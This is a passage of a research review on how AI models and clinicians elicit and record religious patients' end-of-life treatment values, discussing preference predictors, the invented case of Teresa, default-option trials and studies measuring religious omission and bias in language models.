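The predictor's own lead over the surrogates is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. But these surrogates did worse than the 68% average in earlier research. The predictor may look better by comparison because the dilemmas were unusually hard for relatives or because these 12 relatives were unusually poor judges.

A sample this small also provides almost no evidence about uncommon religious choices. In the stroke study mentioned earlier, 5 of 200 patients would have refused a drug that nearly everyone else wanted. If refusals are that rare, a group of 12 patients has about a 74% chance of including none. The predictor could therefore score well without being tested on any patient like a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood.

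Surrogates with access to the predictor did much worse than the predictor alone. They would have been right 81.7% of the time if they had accepted all its answers, but they closed only a quarter of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the predictor's. The predictor could improve a surrogate's accuracy only when she was wrong, it was right and she changed her answer. She couldn't know when it was right and she was wrong, and a daughter who has known her father for fifty years has some reason to trust herself over a program.

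Relatives may also see the decision as theirs. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, found that surrogates thought predictors were a good idea but wanted to decide how to use them. This could be an advantage when religion is involved. If a daughter knows that her father returned to the mosque last winter, she should overrule a system that learned his values two years ago. But if she has left the faith herself, she might overrule a correct prediction because she can't believe that he would want to suffer. Average accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

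### Do language models add anything?

Other experiments suggest that language models are not always the best tool for learning an individual's preferences. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices between treatments and asked it to predict the rest. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments, similar to relatives' accuracy. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Accuracy was higher when the options differed more obviously, so the model did worst on close decisions, where a family would most want help.

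Two studies of organ transplants were less favourable. One, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), tested whether language models could learn a person's moral preferences about which patient should receive a kidney. It reports that showing the models 20 of a person's decisions produced little or no consistent improvement in predicting the others. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could remain undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict people's decisions fairly well, but the language models did not make good use of it.

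*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found that language models did no better than a simple linear model at predicting people's priorities for allocating hearts, even though the language models also had participants' explanations. A linear model scores an option by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. The average weight on years of life gained was 0.37, while the weights on transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and on efficient transport were 0.1 or less.

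Both studies asked people how to allocate organs among strangers, not what they would want for themselves. In a linear model, enough of one good thing can always make up for the loss of another, but a religious prohibition may not work this way. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses red cells, no number of extra years of life compensates for a transfusion, so any finite weight on "avoids blood" misrepresents her. A developer would have to record her refusal as a rule that removes some options before the model compares the rest, and only she could say which blood products the rule covers.

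Her case also illustrates a broader objection to personalised predictors, made in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026). Her doctors don't need a prediction if she carries a signed card refusing blood, and a prediction based only on ten years of emails about work would be little more than a guess. A predictor would be most useful for patients who talked about their values but never about this treatment. Supporters responded the same year in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, pointing out that these decisions often have no medically superior option, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. That is a good argument for finding out what a patient values, but only testing can show whether a model can infer it from her emails.

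### Advising relatives and doctors

A system can also recommend a treatment to the people making the decision. In *Incorporating Patient Values in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues investigated adding patients' values to a model's advice when those patients have lost the capacity to decide. They argue that relatives and clinicians often fail to honour a patient's wishes because of stress, lack of time, misunderstanding or their own biases.

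A model that gives advice has to combine the patient's values with the medical facts, so a relative who disagrees with its recommendation needs to see both. The recommendation might rest on a misreading of the patient's faith, or on a correct reading and an estimate that the ventilator is unlikely to work. The model may also put too little weight on a value it receives, which *The Value Sensitivity Gap* set out to test.

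Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at the University of Washington Bothell, has planned a pilot of an AI surrogate, a system that would infer what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life* describes him as a research fellow in surgery at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. It is not publicly known whether the pilot has begun. Ahmad wrote in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, in October 2025, that no hospital had yet used such systems in clinical practice. He does not test one in the paper, and he says they should not be used if they turn out to be unsafe or incompatible with human dignity.

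Ahmad takes religion more seriously than most of the researchers who have built systems. He gives the example of two patients with the same medical condition, one guided by personal autonomy and the other by family or religious duty. A system that treated them alike because their charts matched would miss this difference. He also argues that wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation is worse than wrongly predicting that she would want it, because the first error may lead to her death, whereas her family and doctors can usually reconsider after the second. He therefore recommends penalising the first error more heavily when training a system.

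Many religious patients would agree, but a system trained this way would recommend resuscitation more often for everyone, including a patient who believes that machines interfere with a death God intends. For her, chest compressions and a week on a ventilator are a serious wrong too, and switching the ventilator off afterwards doesn't undo it.

Ahmad also proposes that surrogates in Muslim settings should encode Islamic values, such as life as a trust from God and decisions through consultation. This would give a system a better vocabulary than individual autonomy alone, but the system could then apply a textbook version of Islam to everyone the hospital has registered as Muslim. He also suggests drawing on a patient's own recorded spiritual preferences, which is safer.

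Ahmad's most practical suggestion is that a note about resuscitation should include who started the discussion, what language they used, and whether relatives or an interpreter were present. In the Belgian interview where a son answered for his mother, someone reading such a note would at least have known that he was in the room. Ahmad also wants systems to date each statement of a patient's values, so that they don't present a "frozen self" as the current one. Both suggestions would help with any AI intermediary, including one that makes no predictions.

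He also makes a riskier suggestion, in which a system tells a family that there is a 90% probability that comfort care matches the patient's wishes, and offers to show the evidence. If the evidence consists of medical notes from doctors who never asked about her faith, the number measures how consistent the notes are. A family could easily mistake it for a measure of how accurately the system predicts her wishes.

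### Do people tell a machine more about their faith?

Some patients might find it easier to discuss religion with a machine because it has no visible faith and they don't have to worry about shocking it or taking up its time. Others might refuse because a machine can't believe in God. Rahman and colleagues cite research linking chatbots with greater self-disclosure, including a study of how people report mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer. But people hide symptoms and beliefs for different reasons, so this is weak evidence about religion. None of the patient studies described here compared what people told a machine about their faith with what they told a nurse, doctor or chaplain.

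The emergency department pilot was also a poor test of this. Patients spoke aloud to a tablet and heard its replies through a speaker, with a research staff member beside them throughout. The Sydney patients who disliked discussing their beliefs behind a curtain, or having staff type them into reports, would have had the same objections to the pilot.

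## What does a failure to elicit or convey religious values look like?

A patient may talk freely about her faith and still get the wrong treatment because of how an assistant asked or what it wrote down. An invented case makes the possible errors easier to compare.

Teresa is 61 and Catholic, and her ovarian cancer has spread to her lungs. Her son is getting married in seven weeks. She tells a hospital's assistant that she is praying for a miracle, that she wants to live until the wedding, and that she doesn't want machines "if God is calling me". The assistant asks how she would know that God was calling her. She says she would know if the doctors no longer expected her to wake up and recognise her family. She would accept a few days on a breathing machine to get over an infection, but she isn't sure about two weeks.

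A faithful summary might read:

> Teresa is praying for a miracle and wants to live until her son's wedding on 12 June. She would accept a ventilator for a few days to get over an illness such as pneumonia, but is undecided about a longer period. She does not want machines "if God is calling me", by which she means if doctors no longer expect her to wake up and know her family. We did not discuss resuscitation.

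A month later, Teresa arrives at the emergency department with pneumonia, too breathless and confused to speak. Her doctor thinks a few days on a ventilator would give her a reasonable chance of getting home. With the faithful summary, the doctor would start the ventilator, review it with the family after a few days, and stop if Teresa was no longer likely to wake. Eight faulty notes could lead elsewhere:

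| Failure | Note | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | "No treatment preferences recorded." | Ventilator, with no agreed point for stopping |
| Leading question | "Does not want machines." | Comfort care only |
| Affiliation taken for belief | "Catholic, so will want life preserved." | Ventilator for as long as it keeps her alive |
| Clinical label | "Hoping for a miracle. Wants everything done." | Ventilator, resuscitation and any further life support |
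| Lost conditions or doubts | "Accepts ventilator in order to reach son's wedding." | Ventilator until the wedding, even if she will never wake |
| Another person's view | "Ready to go to God." (Her sister said this.) | Comfort care only |
| Official doctrine | "Catholic. May refuse burdensome treatment." | Comfort care, if the doctor thinks a ventilator too burdensome |
| Old answer | "Wants full treatment, including long-term ventilation." (She said this two years ago.) | Ventilator with no limit |

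In five of the eight cases, the doctor starts the ventilator, as Teresa wanted. The mistake would appear only days later, when someone had to decide whether to stop it. A hospital that checked only whether the assistant's note led to the right decision that night would miss most of these failures.

### How the errors arise

If an AI assistant never asks a patient how her faith bears on her treatment, the resulting note may contain nothing false, but it isn't neutral, because hospitals tend to extend life unless someone asks them not to. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) point out this tendency in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*.

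A leading question suggests its own answer. If the assistant had asked, "You wouldn't want to be kept alive on machines, would you?", Teresa might have said, "No, not if God is calling me", and a hasty summary would have included only the "no". If the assistant had instead asked whether doctors should give God time to act, she would probably have said yes. Both answers could have been sincere, but a doctor couldn't tell from either one what to do about pneumonia.

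An assistant mistakes affiliation for belief when it infers a patient's wishes from the group she belongs to. Clinicians do this too. One hospital consultant in the British interviews that Khashaba and colleagues analysed said that people from the Middle East, "whether they're Christian, Jewish or Muslim", have certain opinions about the family's role in decisions. Even within one religion, membership is a poor guide to a patient's wishes. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes research that separated actively religious people from those who were only affiliated to a religion. The actively religious respondents wanted more treatment and were less likely to want euthanasia, but a hospital form would record both groups the same way.

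An assistant can state official doctrine correctly and still misrepresent a patient's values. Some Catholics, for example, hold themselves to a stricter rule than the Church's teaching on burdensome treatment. Blackler, a social worker and ethics consultant, describes one of them, Eduardo, a devout man with cancer who believed that only God would decide when he died and that his own job was to keep fighting. Another was a father in a Canadian legal case who, according to the record, believed that life was a gift from God and that "it is a duty to do everything to preserve it".

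A clinical label replaces what the patient said with a phrase that staff already know how to act on. The most familiar example is "wants everything done." *More patterns on palliative care identity* (2026), a palliative care clinician's reflections on practice, describes families who say "do everything" to ask for relief from suffering, to ask for one more treatment, or to avoid feeling guilty later. *Discussing treatment preferences with patients who want "everything"* (2009) advises clinicians to ask what balance of burden and benefit the patient could tolerate, and which spiritual, emotional or family concerns lie behind the request, rather than take it at face value.

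Psychological labels can be just as misleading. Some religious coping questionnaires count "I prayed for a miracle" as negative coping. *Praying for a Miracle* reports a study in which answers to this item correlated much more with the positive items than with the negative ones. An assistant that summarised Teresa's prayer as "in denial" would make a similar mistake, and her doctor might then discount everything else she said.

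Conditions and doubts are easy to lose because a summary usually reads better without them. Teresa's "if God is calling me" sets the limit on her treatment, and the doctor knows from "I'm not sure about two weeks" when to talk to the family again.

Relatives and clergy often speak for patients, and an assistant may record what they say as the patient's own view. *Everything has been tried and his heart can't recover…* (Yim, Hashmi and colleagues, 2022) examined 41 end-of-life disputes in which someone had used the phrase "do everything" or something similar. All had reached an Ontario tribunal that settles disagreements between doctors and surrogates, the people who decide for patients. The tribunal knew the patient's own earlier wishes in 11 cases. Only three of those patients had wanted life-sustaining treatment, but all 11 surrogates asked for it. Families who agree with the doctors rarely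 end up before a tribunal, so the gap is probably much smaller in ordinary care.

The views of clergy need similar care. Smith reports expert advice that doctors consider encouraging a patient to bring members of her faith community into the discussion, but the experts also warn that the community might reinforce her resistance to treatment. If Teresa says she will follow her priest's advice, his advice becomes part of her view, but if he volunteers an opinion in the corridor, the note should attribute it to him.

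An assistant misleads clinicians when it presents a patient's old answer as current. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies and found more changes of mind in studies that measured preferences more often. This is partly because researchers had more chances to notice a change. In three studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. Teresa gave her earlier answer before her cancer spread, so both her health and her understanding of it have changed since.

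Failing to ask about a patient's values is a form of omission, and so is leaving out a condition the patient attached to an answer. An assistant flattens the patient's view if it infers belief from religious affiliation or doctrine, and steers it by asking leading questions. The sister's statement and the answer from two years earlier fit none of these terms well, because each was once someone's sincere view. Recording who was present and dating each statement, as Ahmad suggests, would help in these cases. Researchers have begun to measure some of the failures in language models, including omission, favouritism between faiths, and advice that takes too little account of a patient's values.

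### What patients mean by a miracle

*AMEN in Challenging Conversations* (Cooper, Ferguson and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey in which 57% of American adults said God could save a family member even after doctors had declared treatment futile. About one in five of the medical workers surveyed also believed God could reverse a hopeless outcome.

Parents who believe in miracles or divine intervention can make different treatment decisions. In interviews for *Exploring the vagueness of Religion & Spirituality in complex pediatric decision-making*, nearly half of the parents of seriously ill children spoke of such beliefs. Three sets of parents insisted on attempts at resuscitation because they believed in miracles. Another parent demanded that doctors stop a child's blood pressure medicine, trusting God to "take care of it" if the child had a stroke. One of the couples who had insisted on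 resuscitation still held their belief ("We just believe that God knew") when they later agreed to withdraw treatment.

People may also use the word "miracle" for different purposes. *On miracles and medicine*, a thesis on clinical ethics, distinguishes three. Talk of a miracle may be political, an attempt to take authority over the decision away from the medical team. It may be doxological, an expression of faith in God's providence. Or it may be existential, a way of asking how the speaker stands in relation to God and the world.

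Teresa's "I'm praying for a miracle" could serve any or all of these purposes. If she means the doctors have given up on her too soon, she may need to discuss her prognosis or get a second opinion. If she is praising God, the remark may have no bearing on the ventilator. If she is wondering why God has let this happen, a chaplain could help more than another question about treatment.

The thesis is by Bibler, who later wrote *Responding to Those Who Hope for a Miracle* with Shinall and Stahl. Their classification concerns how the speaker thinks of God, her community and herself. It was meant for ethicists, but an assistant could also draw useful questions from it. Does Teresa think God needs the ventilator to give him time? Would her parish see stopping treatment as a loss of faith? Does she think she has a part to play in bringing the miracle about? Eduardo, for example, believed that God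 would cure him as long as he remained faithful, so agreeing to stop treatment might have felt to him like forfeiting the cure.

Patients can also hope for a miracle while making practical plans. In *Hope and despair in cancer and other illnesses*, Cherny, Chochinov and colleagues (2026) consider this common and see a problem mainly when hope becomes so rigid that it prevents patients from making informed decisions or preparing for death. Teresa is praying to be cured while setting limits on her treatment, so an assistant has no reason to treat her prayer as a misunderstanding.

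Serious conflict over miracles occurs but may be uncommon. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes 203 cases in a children's unit where doctors had recommended limiting or withdrawing treatment. The doctors reached agreement with the family in 186. In 11 of the other 17 cases, the family expected a miraculous cure. The figures don't show how many of the families who agreed were also praying for one.

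### How clinicians learn to respond

Cooper and colleagues, a team of a chaplain, a nurse and two doctors at Johns Hopkins, developed the AMEN protocol (affirm, meet, educate, no matter what) for these conversations. The clinician affirms the patient's hope ("I am hopeful, too") and meets her where she is ("I join you in hoping (or praying) for a miracle"). The clinician then educates her ("And I want to speak to you about some medical issues") and promises to stay with her no matter what happens.

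The word "and" matters in the third step. If a doctor says, "I hope so too, but…", the patient hears her hope dismissed, and the doctor seems to be competing with God. With "and", the doctor can say that bringing the miracle is God's role and giving medical information is the doctor's.

AMEN is an incomplete way to find out what a patient values, because none of its four steps is a question. The most useful question appears elsewhere in the article: "For what purpose, this miracle?" A patient might answer that he wants to hold his first grandchild or see his youngest child graduate. Teresa would probably mention the wedding, and her doctor could then discuss which treatments might allow her to attend.

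Cooper and colleagues judge the AMEN protocol by whether patient and clinician keep talking, not by whether the patient accepts the doctor's recommendation. This is a sensible goal, but their evidence that AMEN achieves it is one nurse's account of a conversation that went well. They also warn that families will resist if they sense the protocol is a way to manipulate them.

Other advice differs on how far a clinician should engage with a patient's religion. *Discussing Spiritual Issues at the End of Life* (Huffman, 2002) summarises guidance by Lo and colleagues, who also favour saying "I hope so". They suggest reflecting the patient's beliefs back to her and asking how she sees God's involvement in her illness, but advise doctors not to argue with a family's belief in miracles, discuss theology without training, or invite patients to take part in religious rituals. The experts in Smith's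 article think doctors have some obligation to challenge religious refusals of treatment the patient needs, provided they do so respectfully.

Stonestreet, Antunes and Elk (2022), in *Honoring Black Hopes*, argue that neutrality can be a way to avoid a family's pain. They discuss a documentary in which a doctor assures the daughter of a dying Black patient that the whole team is hoping for a miracle, but she seems unconvinced. Stonestreet, a hospital chaplain, came to believe that the clinician has to share the family's hope while admitting how uncertain the outcome is. He bases this on his own experience, not on a comparison of methods. The article also connects these conversations to Black families' trust in doctors, which a history of racism in medicine has damaged. A family that says it trusts God may partly mean that it doesn't trust the hospital, and an assistant that recorded only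 the family's religious beliefs would miss that distrust.

An assistant can use some of these techniques. It can ask what the miracle would be for, use "and" instead of "but", and avoid arguing. It can't truthfully say that it is praying, or promise to be with the patient at every step. Challenging her beliefs would also conflict with its job of reporting them. If her doctor thinks she is refusing something she needs, the doctor can raise it with her after reading an accurate note.

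### When the question helps form the answer

So far, Teresa has had a view that the assistant could report well or badly. But she may never have thought about spending two weeks on a ventilator until someone asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them.

Slovic begins with a joke about three baseball umpires, each of whom represents a view of preferences. The first calls pitches as he sees them. In this view, a preference is like body temperature, a fact that people report with some error. The second calls them as they are. In this view, people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research best fits this last view, that people form their preferences when asked for them.

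Much of this research tests a principle called procedure invariance, which holds that a person's preference between two options should not depend on how someone asks about it. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average:

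- Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9
- Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, so neither their choices nor their prices clearly showed their real preference.

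One explanation is that people focus on whatever resembles the answer they're asked for. A price is an amount of money, so people pricing a bet think mostly about how much they could win, whereas people choosing between bets think more about their chance of winning. In a later experiment, replacing cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners reduced these reversals from 41% to 24%.

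Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals and finally succeeded in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Patients deciding about the end of life can't learn this way, because they can't experience dying on a ventilator and then choose again.

A casino bet is trivial compared with a religious conviction, and the theory doesn't imply that people make up all their values on the spot. Teresa already had her faith and her wish to see her son married, but the conversation may create the link between these and a particular treatment. If the assistant asks first about the wedding, she may think about gaining time and accept two weeks on the ventilator. If it asks first about machines, she may think about lying unconscious and refuse. Researchers would have to test whether religious patients respond this way.

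### The default-option trial

Halpern and colleagues tested how much a form's layout affects real advance directives. They randomly assigned 132 outpatients in Philadelphia, who were at least 50 and had incurable lung or chest disease, to one of three forms with the same options. One form had comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had life extension ticked, and the standard form had nothing ticked. Patients could cross out the ticked choice and initial another.

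The researchers analysed responses from the 94 patients who returned completed forms. Comfort was the overall goal for 77% of patients whose form had that option already ticked, 61% of those with the standard form, and 43% of those whose form had life extension already ticked. The forms also affected decisions about particular treatments. In the same order, 54%, 45% and 26% of patients declined a feeding tube, and 42%, 32% and 20% declined resuscitation.

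An investigator then phoned the patients, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 reconsidered. One changed the person who would decide for him, and the other never sent back a new form. Patients were highly satisfied whichever form they had used. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients don't have deep-seated preferences about these treatments.

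Other trials found similar effects. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) randomised 515 patients at clinics in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. Among those who returned valid forms, 63.5% chose comfort care when it was already ticked, 49.5% when nothing was ticked and 37.5% when life extension was already ticked. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, 66% chose life extension when it was already ticked, compared with 37.2% on a similar form with nothing ticked.

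These results don't show that patients had no values. Some may have read the tick as the hospital's recommendation and followed it because they trusted the hospital. In the first trial, more than four in ten patients given the life-extending form crossed out its main choice, so many had a view strong enough to resist the default. One man, who may have had the clearest values of anyone in the study, rewrote his form so completely that the researchers couldn't classify his choices and left him out of the analysis.

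Belonging to a religion was clearly not enough to prevent the effect, because only 15 of the 132 patients said they had no affiliation, too few to explain such large differences. But affiliation doesn't show how much these patients' beliefs mattered to their treatment choices. A Jehovah's Witness would be unlikely to accept a transfusion just because the box was already ticked, whereas a Catholic who had never connected her faith with feeding tubes might well leave the box ticked.

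In the larger trial, the forms also did not change patients' later care. Time spent out of hospital, intensive care admissions and quality of life were similar in all three groups, perhaps because doctors and families made the decisions afresh when the time came. An assistant's note could have more influence, especially if a doctor reads it minutes before deciding.

It is unclear whether religious values are more stable than other preferences. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, found that only 61% of patients continued to give the same importance to extending life, while at least 80% did so for comfort, independence and three other aims. Murali and colleagues, however, found no difference in stability between broad goals and preferences about particular treatments. *Exploring older people’s end-of-life care preferences over time*, a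 2025 review, found only one study of spiritual preferences.

### Fidelity when there is no fixed answer

If Teresa had no view about two weeks on a ventilator before the conversation, there was no existing view for the note to record. Whether the note is faithful must then depend partly on how the assistant asked, what it told her and whether it let her change her mind. A reasonable test is whether she would endorse that process on reflection, knowing how it might have influenced her.

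CBHD's *A New Online Tool for Creating an Advance Directive* describes a tool from a Christian bioethics centre that takes users down different paths depending on their values. Users who ask for every technology that might help are offered a video about the dangers of overtreatment, and can then choose again. Every user is offered a video on death that also presents the Christian gospel. The videos are optional, and a Christian who wants guidance from her own tradition might be glad of them. But the article also recommends completing the directive with an unbelieving relative as "a great way to share the gospel with them". A relative who thought he was only recording his wishes could fairly object.

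Asking patients whether they endorse their choices is a weak test if it happens only at the end. Nearly all the patients in Halpern's study kept their choices after learning about the defaults, although many would probably have chosen differently on a form with different defaults. They may have found more than one answer acceptable, or not wanted to reopen a difficult subject.

Asking patients to think harder may not help either. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, Rubin, Buehler and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 199 seriously ill hospital patients to two groups and asked them questions about imagined situations. One group answered at once, while trying to remember a five-digit number. The other waited at least a minute and then explained each answer. Almost the same proportions accepted a breathing tube (59% and 60%) and a feeding tube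 (42% and 44%). But the patients who deliberated were more likely to prefer a low-intensity approach overall (45% compared with 30%).

Rubin's team also found that deliberation did not reduce how often patients accepted treatments that would leave them in a condition they rated as no better than death. The study tested a minute or so of thinking alone, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from talking to a sister or a priest over several days.

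An assistant could begin with an open question instead of only asking for agreement, avoid suggesting a default, and return to the hardest point on another day in different words. Cherny and colleagues describe a woman with metastatic cancer who felt certain in the mornings that she was declining and planned visits with her grandchildren in the evenings. If Teresa refuses two weeks on a ventilator one morning and accepts them the next evening, the assistant should tell her that her answers differ and ask what she makes of that, rather than choose one or average them. If she still doesn't know what she wants, her doctor and her sister should see both answers, with their dates.

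## Do language models omit religion, favour some faiths or reduce people to a label?

Researchers have tested language models for several failures that could spoil a note about Teresa. Some counted how often models bring up religion unprompted. Others compared what models write about different faiths, or changed a single label and checked whether the answer changed. Most of this research was outside medicine, and very few of the studies involved a patient deciding about treatment.

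### Leaving religion out

Someone who asks a chatbot how to save a marriage after an affair will probably get an answer that doesn't mention religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) introduced AllFaith, a benchmark of 150 everyday questions about subjects such as grief, marriage, addiction and honesty. The questions don't ask about religion, but many people would draw on their faith to answer them. The researchers put them to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check each answer for any reference to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Only 8.4% of the answers contained one.

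A response could earn full marks just by suggesting prayer or meditation, or by including a priest in a list of people to talk to. The researchers did not judge whether the reference to religion was accurate or useful, so the score probably overstates how often models treated religion as a serious source of help.

The choice of questions had the opposite effect. Wingate's team began with 343 questions. Of these, 205 came from real conversations with ChatGPT, after language models had filtered out those that could be answered well without religion being an important part of the answer, and 138 came from Latter-day Saint materials, a Jewish non-profit and two Christian universities. The team then asked 1,125 American adults how far they would expect an answer to each question to mention religion, and kept the 150 questions where the models' answers differed most from people's expectations.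 A benchmark built this way is bound to produce a low score. It could show whether later models improve, but 0.084 is not an estimate of how often models leave religion out in general.

The survey is also weaker evidence of what people want from a chatbot than it first appears. Respondents rated each question from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the averages were mostly near 3, or "maybe". The instructions described a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone might expect a friend to mention prayer but find it odd from a chatbot.

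Across all 343 questions, the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.257, a figure that does not depend on the final selection of questions. This suggests that when models mention religion only loosely matches when people would expect them to. However, people's ratings varied little between topics, which would have kept the correlation low in any case.

Two of the paper's examples show how hard it is to define an omission. GPT-5.4 lost the point on "How old is the universe?" for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation stories. It also scored 0 on a question from someone who had made many mistakes in the past year, even though it suggested talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", which arguably met the standard for a point.

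Wingate and colleagues also contradict themselves about which topics are least likely to prompt models to mention religion. Their abstract and discussion say practical situations such as grief and marriage, but their results section reports higher scores for grief than for ethics or the meaning of life. Brown (2026) repeated the abstract's version in a magazine article, *Is AI really neutral about religion?* Neither pattern is reliable enough to guide the design of an assistant until the researchers resolve the contradiction.

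None of the 150 questions is about a treatment decision, and the models had no instructions about their role. The benchmark therefore offers a clue to what an assistant might do by default with a patient who hasn't mentioned her faith. If a model seldom suggests a priest to a grieving widow, a hospital would be unwise to assume that it will ask a patient how her faith affects her decision about a ventilator. Developers can address this by instructing the assistant to ask. AllFaith can't show how well a model would follow up after a patient said that her treatment was in God's hands, because the researchers removed questions with religious wording from the conversations they used.

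### Encouraging some conversions more than others

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), from the same consortium of religious universities, tested whether 20 models treat faiths alike. A simulated user told each model that they had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another, then asked for the model's thoughts. The study covered 14 positions, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 possible moves from one to another. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

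To measure unequal treatment, the researchers compared the advice about joining each religion with the advice about leaving it. For a religion r, J_r is a model's average rating across all the moves into that religion, and L_r is its average across all the moves out. The model's asymmetry is the average size of the gap between the two, over all R religions:

Asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J_r − L_r|

An invented example with three faiths shows how this works. Suppose a model's answers about the six possible moves receive these ratings:

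| Faith | Joining | J | Leaving | L | J − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 from B, 5 from C | 5.5 | 3 to B, 3 to C | 3 | +2.5 |
| B | 3 from A, 5 from C | 4 | 6 to A, 2 to C | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 from A, 2 from B | 2.5 | 5 to A, 5 to B | 5 | −2.5 |

The asymmetry is (2.5 + 0 + 2.5) / 3, or about 1.7 points. The model favours A and disfavours C. The differences in the last column always add up to zero, because each move into one faith is also a move out of another. A model therefore can't favour one faith on this measure without disfavouring at least one other. If a model strongly discouraged people from joining C, A and B would look slightly favoured even if the model treated those two alike.

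All 20 models showed some asymmetry. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. Calling atheism and agnosticism disfavoured is a little misleading, since models tended to support people in joining them, though less strongly than in leaving them.

Catholicism and the Jehovah's Witnesses were the only religions on which all the models agreed, favouring the first and disfavouring the second. They disagreed so much about nine of the others that the researchers could not report a shared preference. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. A hospital that replaced one company's model with another's might therefore unintentionally change how its assistant treats Buddhist patients.

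Unequal treatment isn't necessarily bias. Some religions don't accept converts, some demand much more of their members than others, and some make leaving very hard, so identical advice about every conversion would ignore real differences. Israelsen and colleagues take no position on which differences in the models' answers are justified. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the models' warnings were true and whether the models gave similar warnings about religions that pose similar difficulties. The ratings measured only how encouraging an answer was. GPT-5.4 was also told that the task was to detect bias, which may have affected its ratings.

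The result for Jehovah's Witnesses is the most relevant to medicine. Models had 58% higher odds of encouraging someone to leave the Witnesses than to leave Catholicism, and 67% lower odds of encouraging someone to join. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the Witnesses' failed prophecies and the psychological harm that leaving can cause. GPT-5.4 advised a Protestant to read former members' testimonies before committing.

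Some of this may be good advice for a person thinking of joining, but a Witness in hospital has already joined. She needs an assistant to record accurately which blood products she accepts. If a model's negative treatment of her religion carried over to this task, the model might write that her organisation forbids transfusion when she had said that she herself refuses it, or repeatedly ask her whether she is sure. A doctor may have good reason to check whether relatives or elders are pressuring a patient to refuse, but an assistant that asked only Witnesses about pressure would be steering them.

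Israelsen and colleagues did not test whether the pattern carries over. A hospital could test this fairly easily by giving an assistant two versions of the same conversation, one in which a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood and one in which a patient refuses it for a non-religious reason. The assistant's two notes should state the refusal equally firmly.

### Religion in clinical choices

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the study that comes closest to medical decisions, tested ten models for six kinds of bias in healthcare, using two tasks. The models showed more bias about religion than about race or income when they had to choose between people, but much less when they only matched words to groups. The religious tests involved Buddhism, Islam and Judaism.

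In the association task, a model had to assign each word in a list of favourable and unfavourable words to one of two groups. An even split scored 0 and a complete stereotype scored 1. The score for religion was 0.18, compared with 0.61 for race. A model would score 0.18 if it assigned 59% of the favourable words to one group and 59% of the unfavourable words to the other.

In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of two invented people from different groups, then decided which better fitted a favourable description, such as "adherent", and which an unfavourable one, such as "resistant". Religion had the highest score of the six categories, at 0.40. An even split again scored 0, so about 70% of the choices followed the stereotype. In scenarios about religious accommodations such as special diets, Jia and colleagues report that models like DeepSeek-Chat often defaulted to standard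 hospital protocols and treated the patient's request as a "complication".

That last finding would matter a great deal if it held for current models. A doctor can plan around a patient's wish to fast during Ramadan, but an assistant that described the fast as a complication would encourage the doctor to talk her out of it. However, the article doesn't report how often this happened, and the 0.40 is hard to interpret because the models had to choose one person and could not answer that both seemed equally suitable. With no other information, a model with only a slight tendency in one direction might choose the same way most of the time. An assistant that interviews patients also has no reason to rank a Muslim against a Christian, since it writes about one person at a time.

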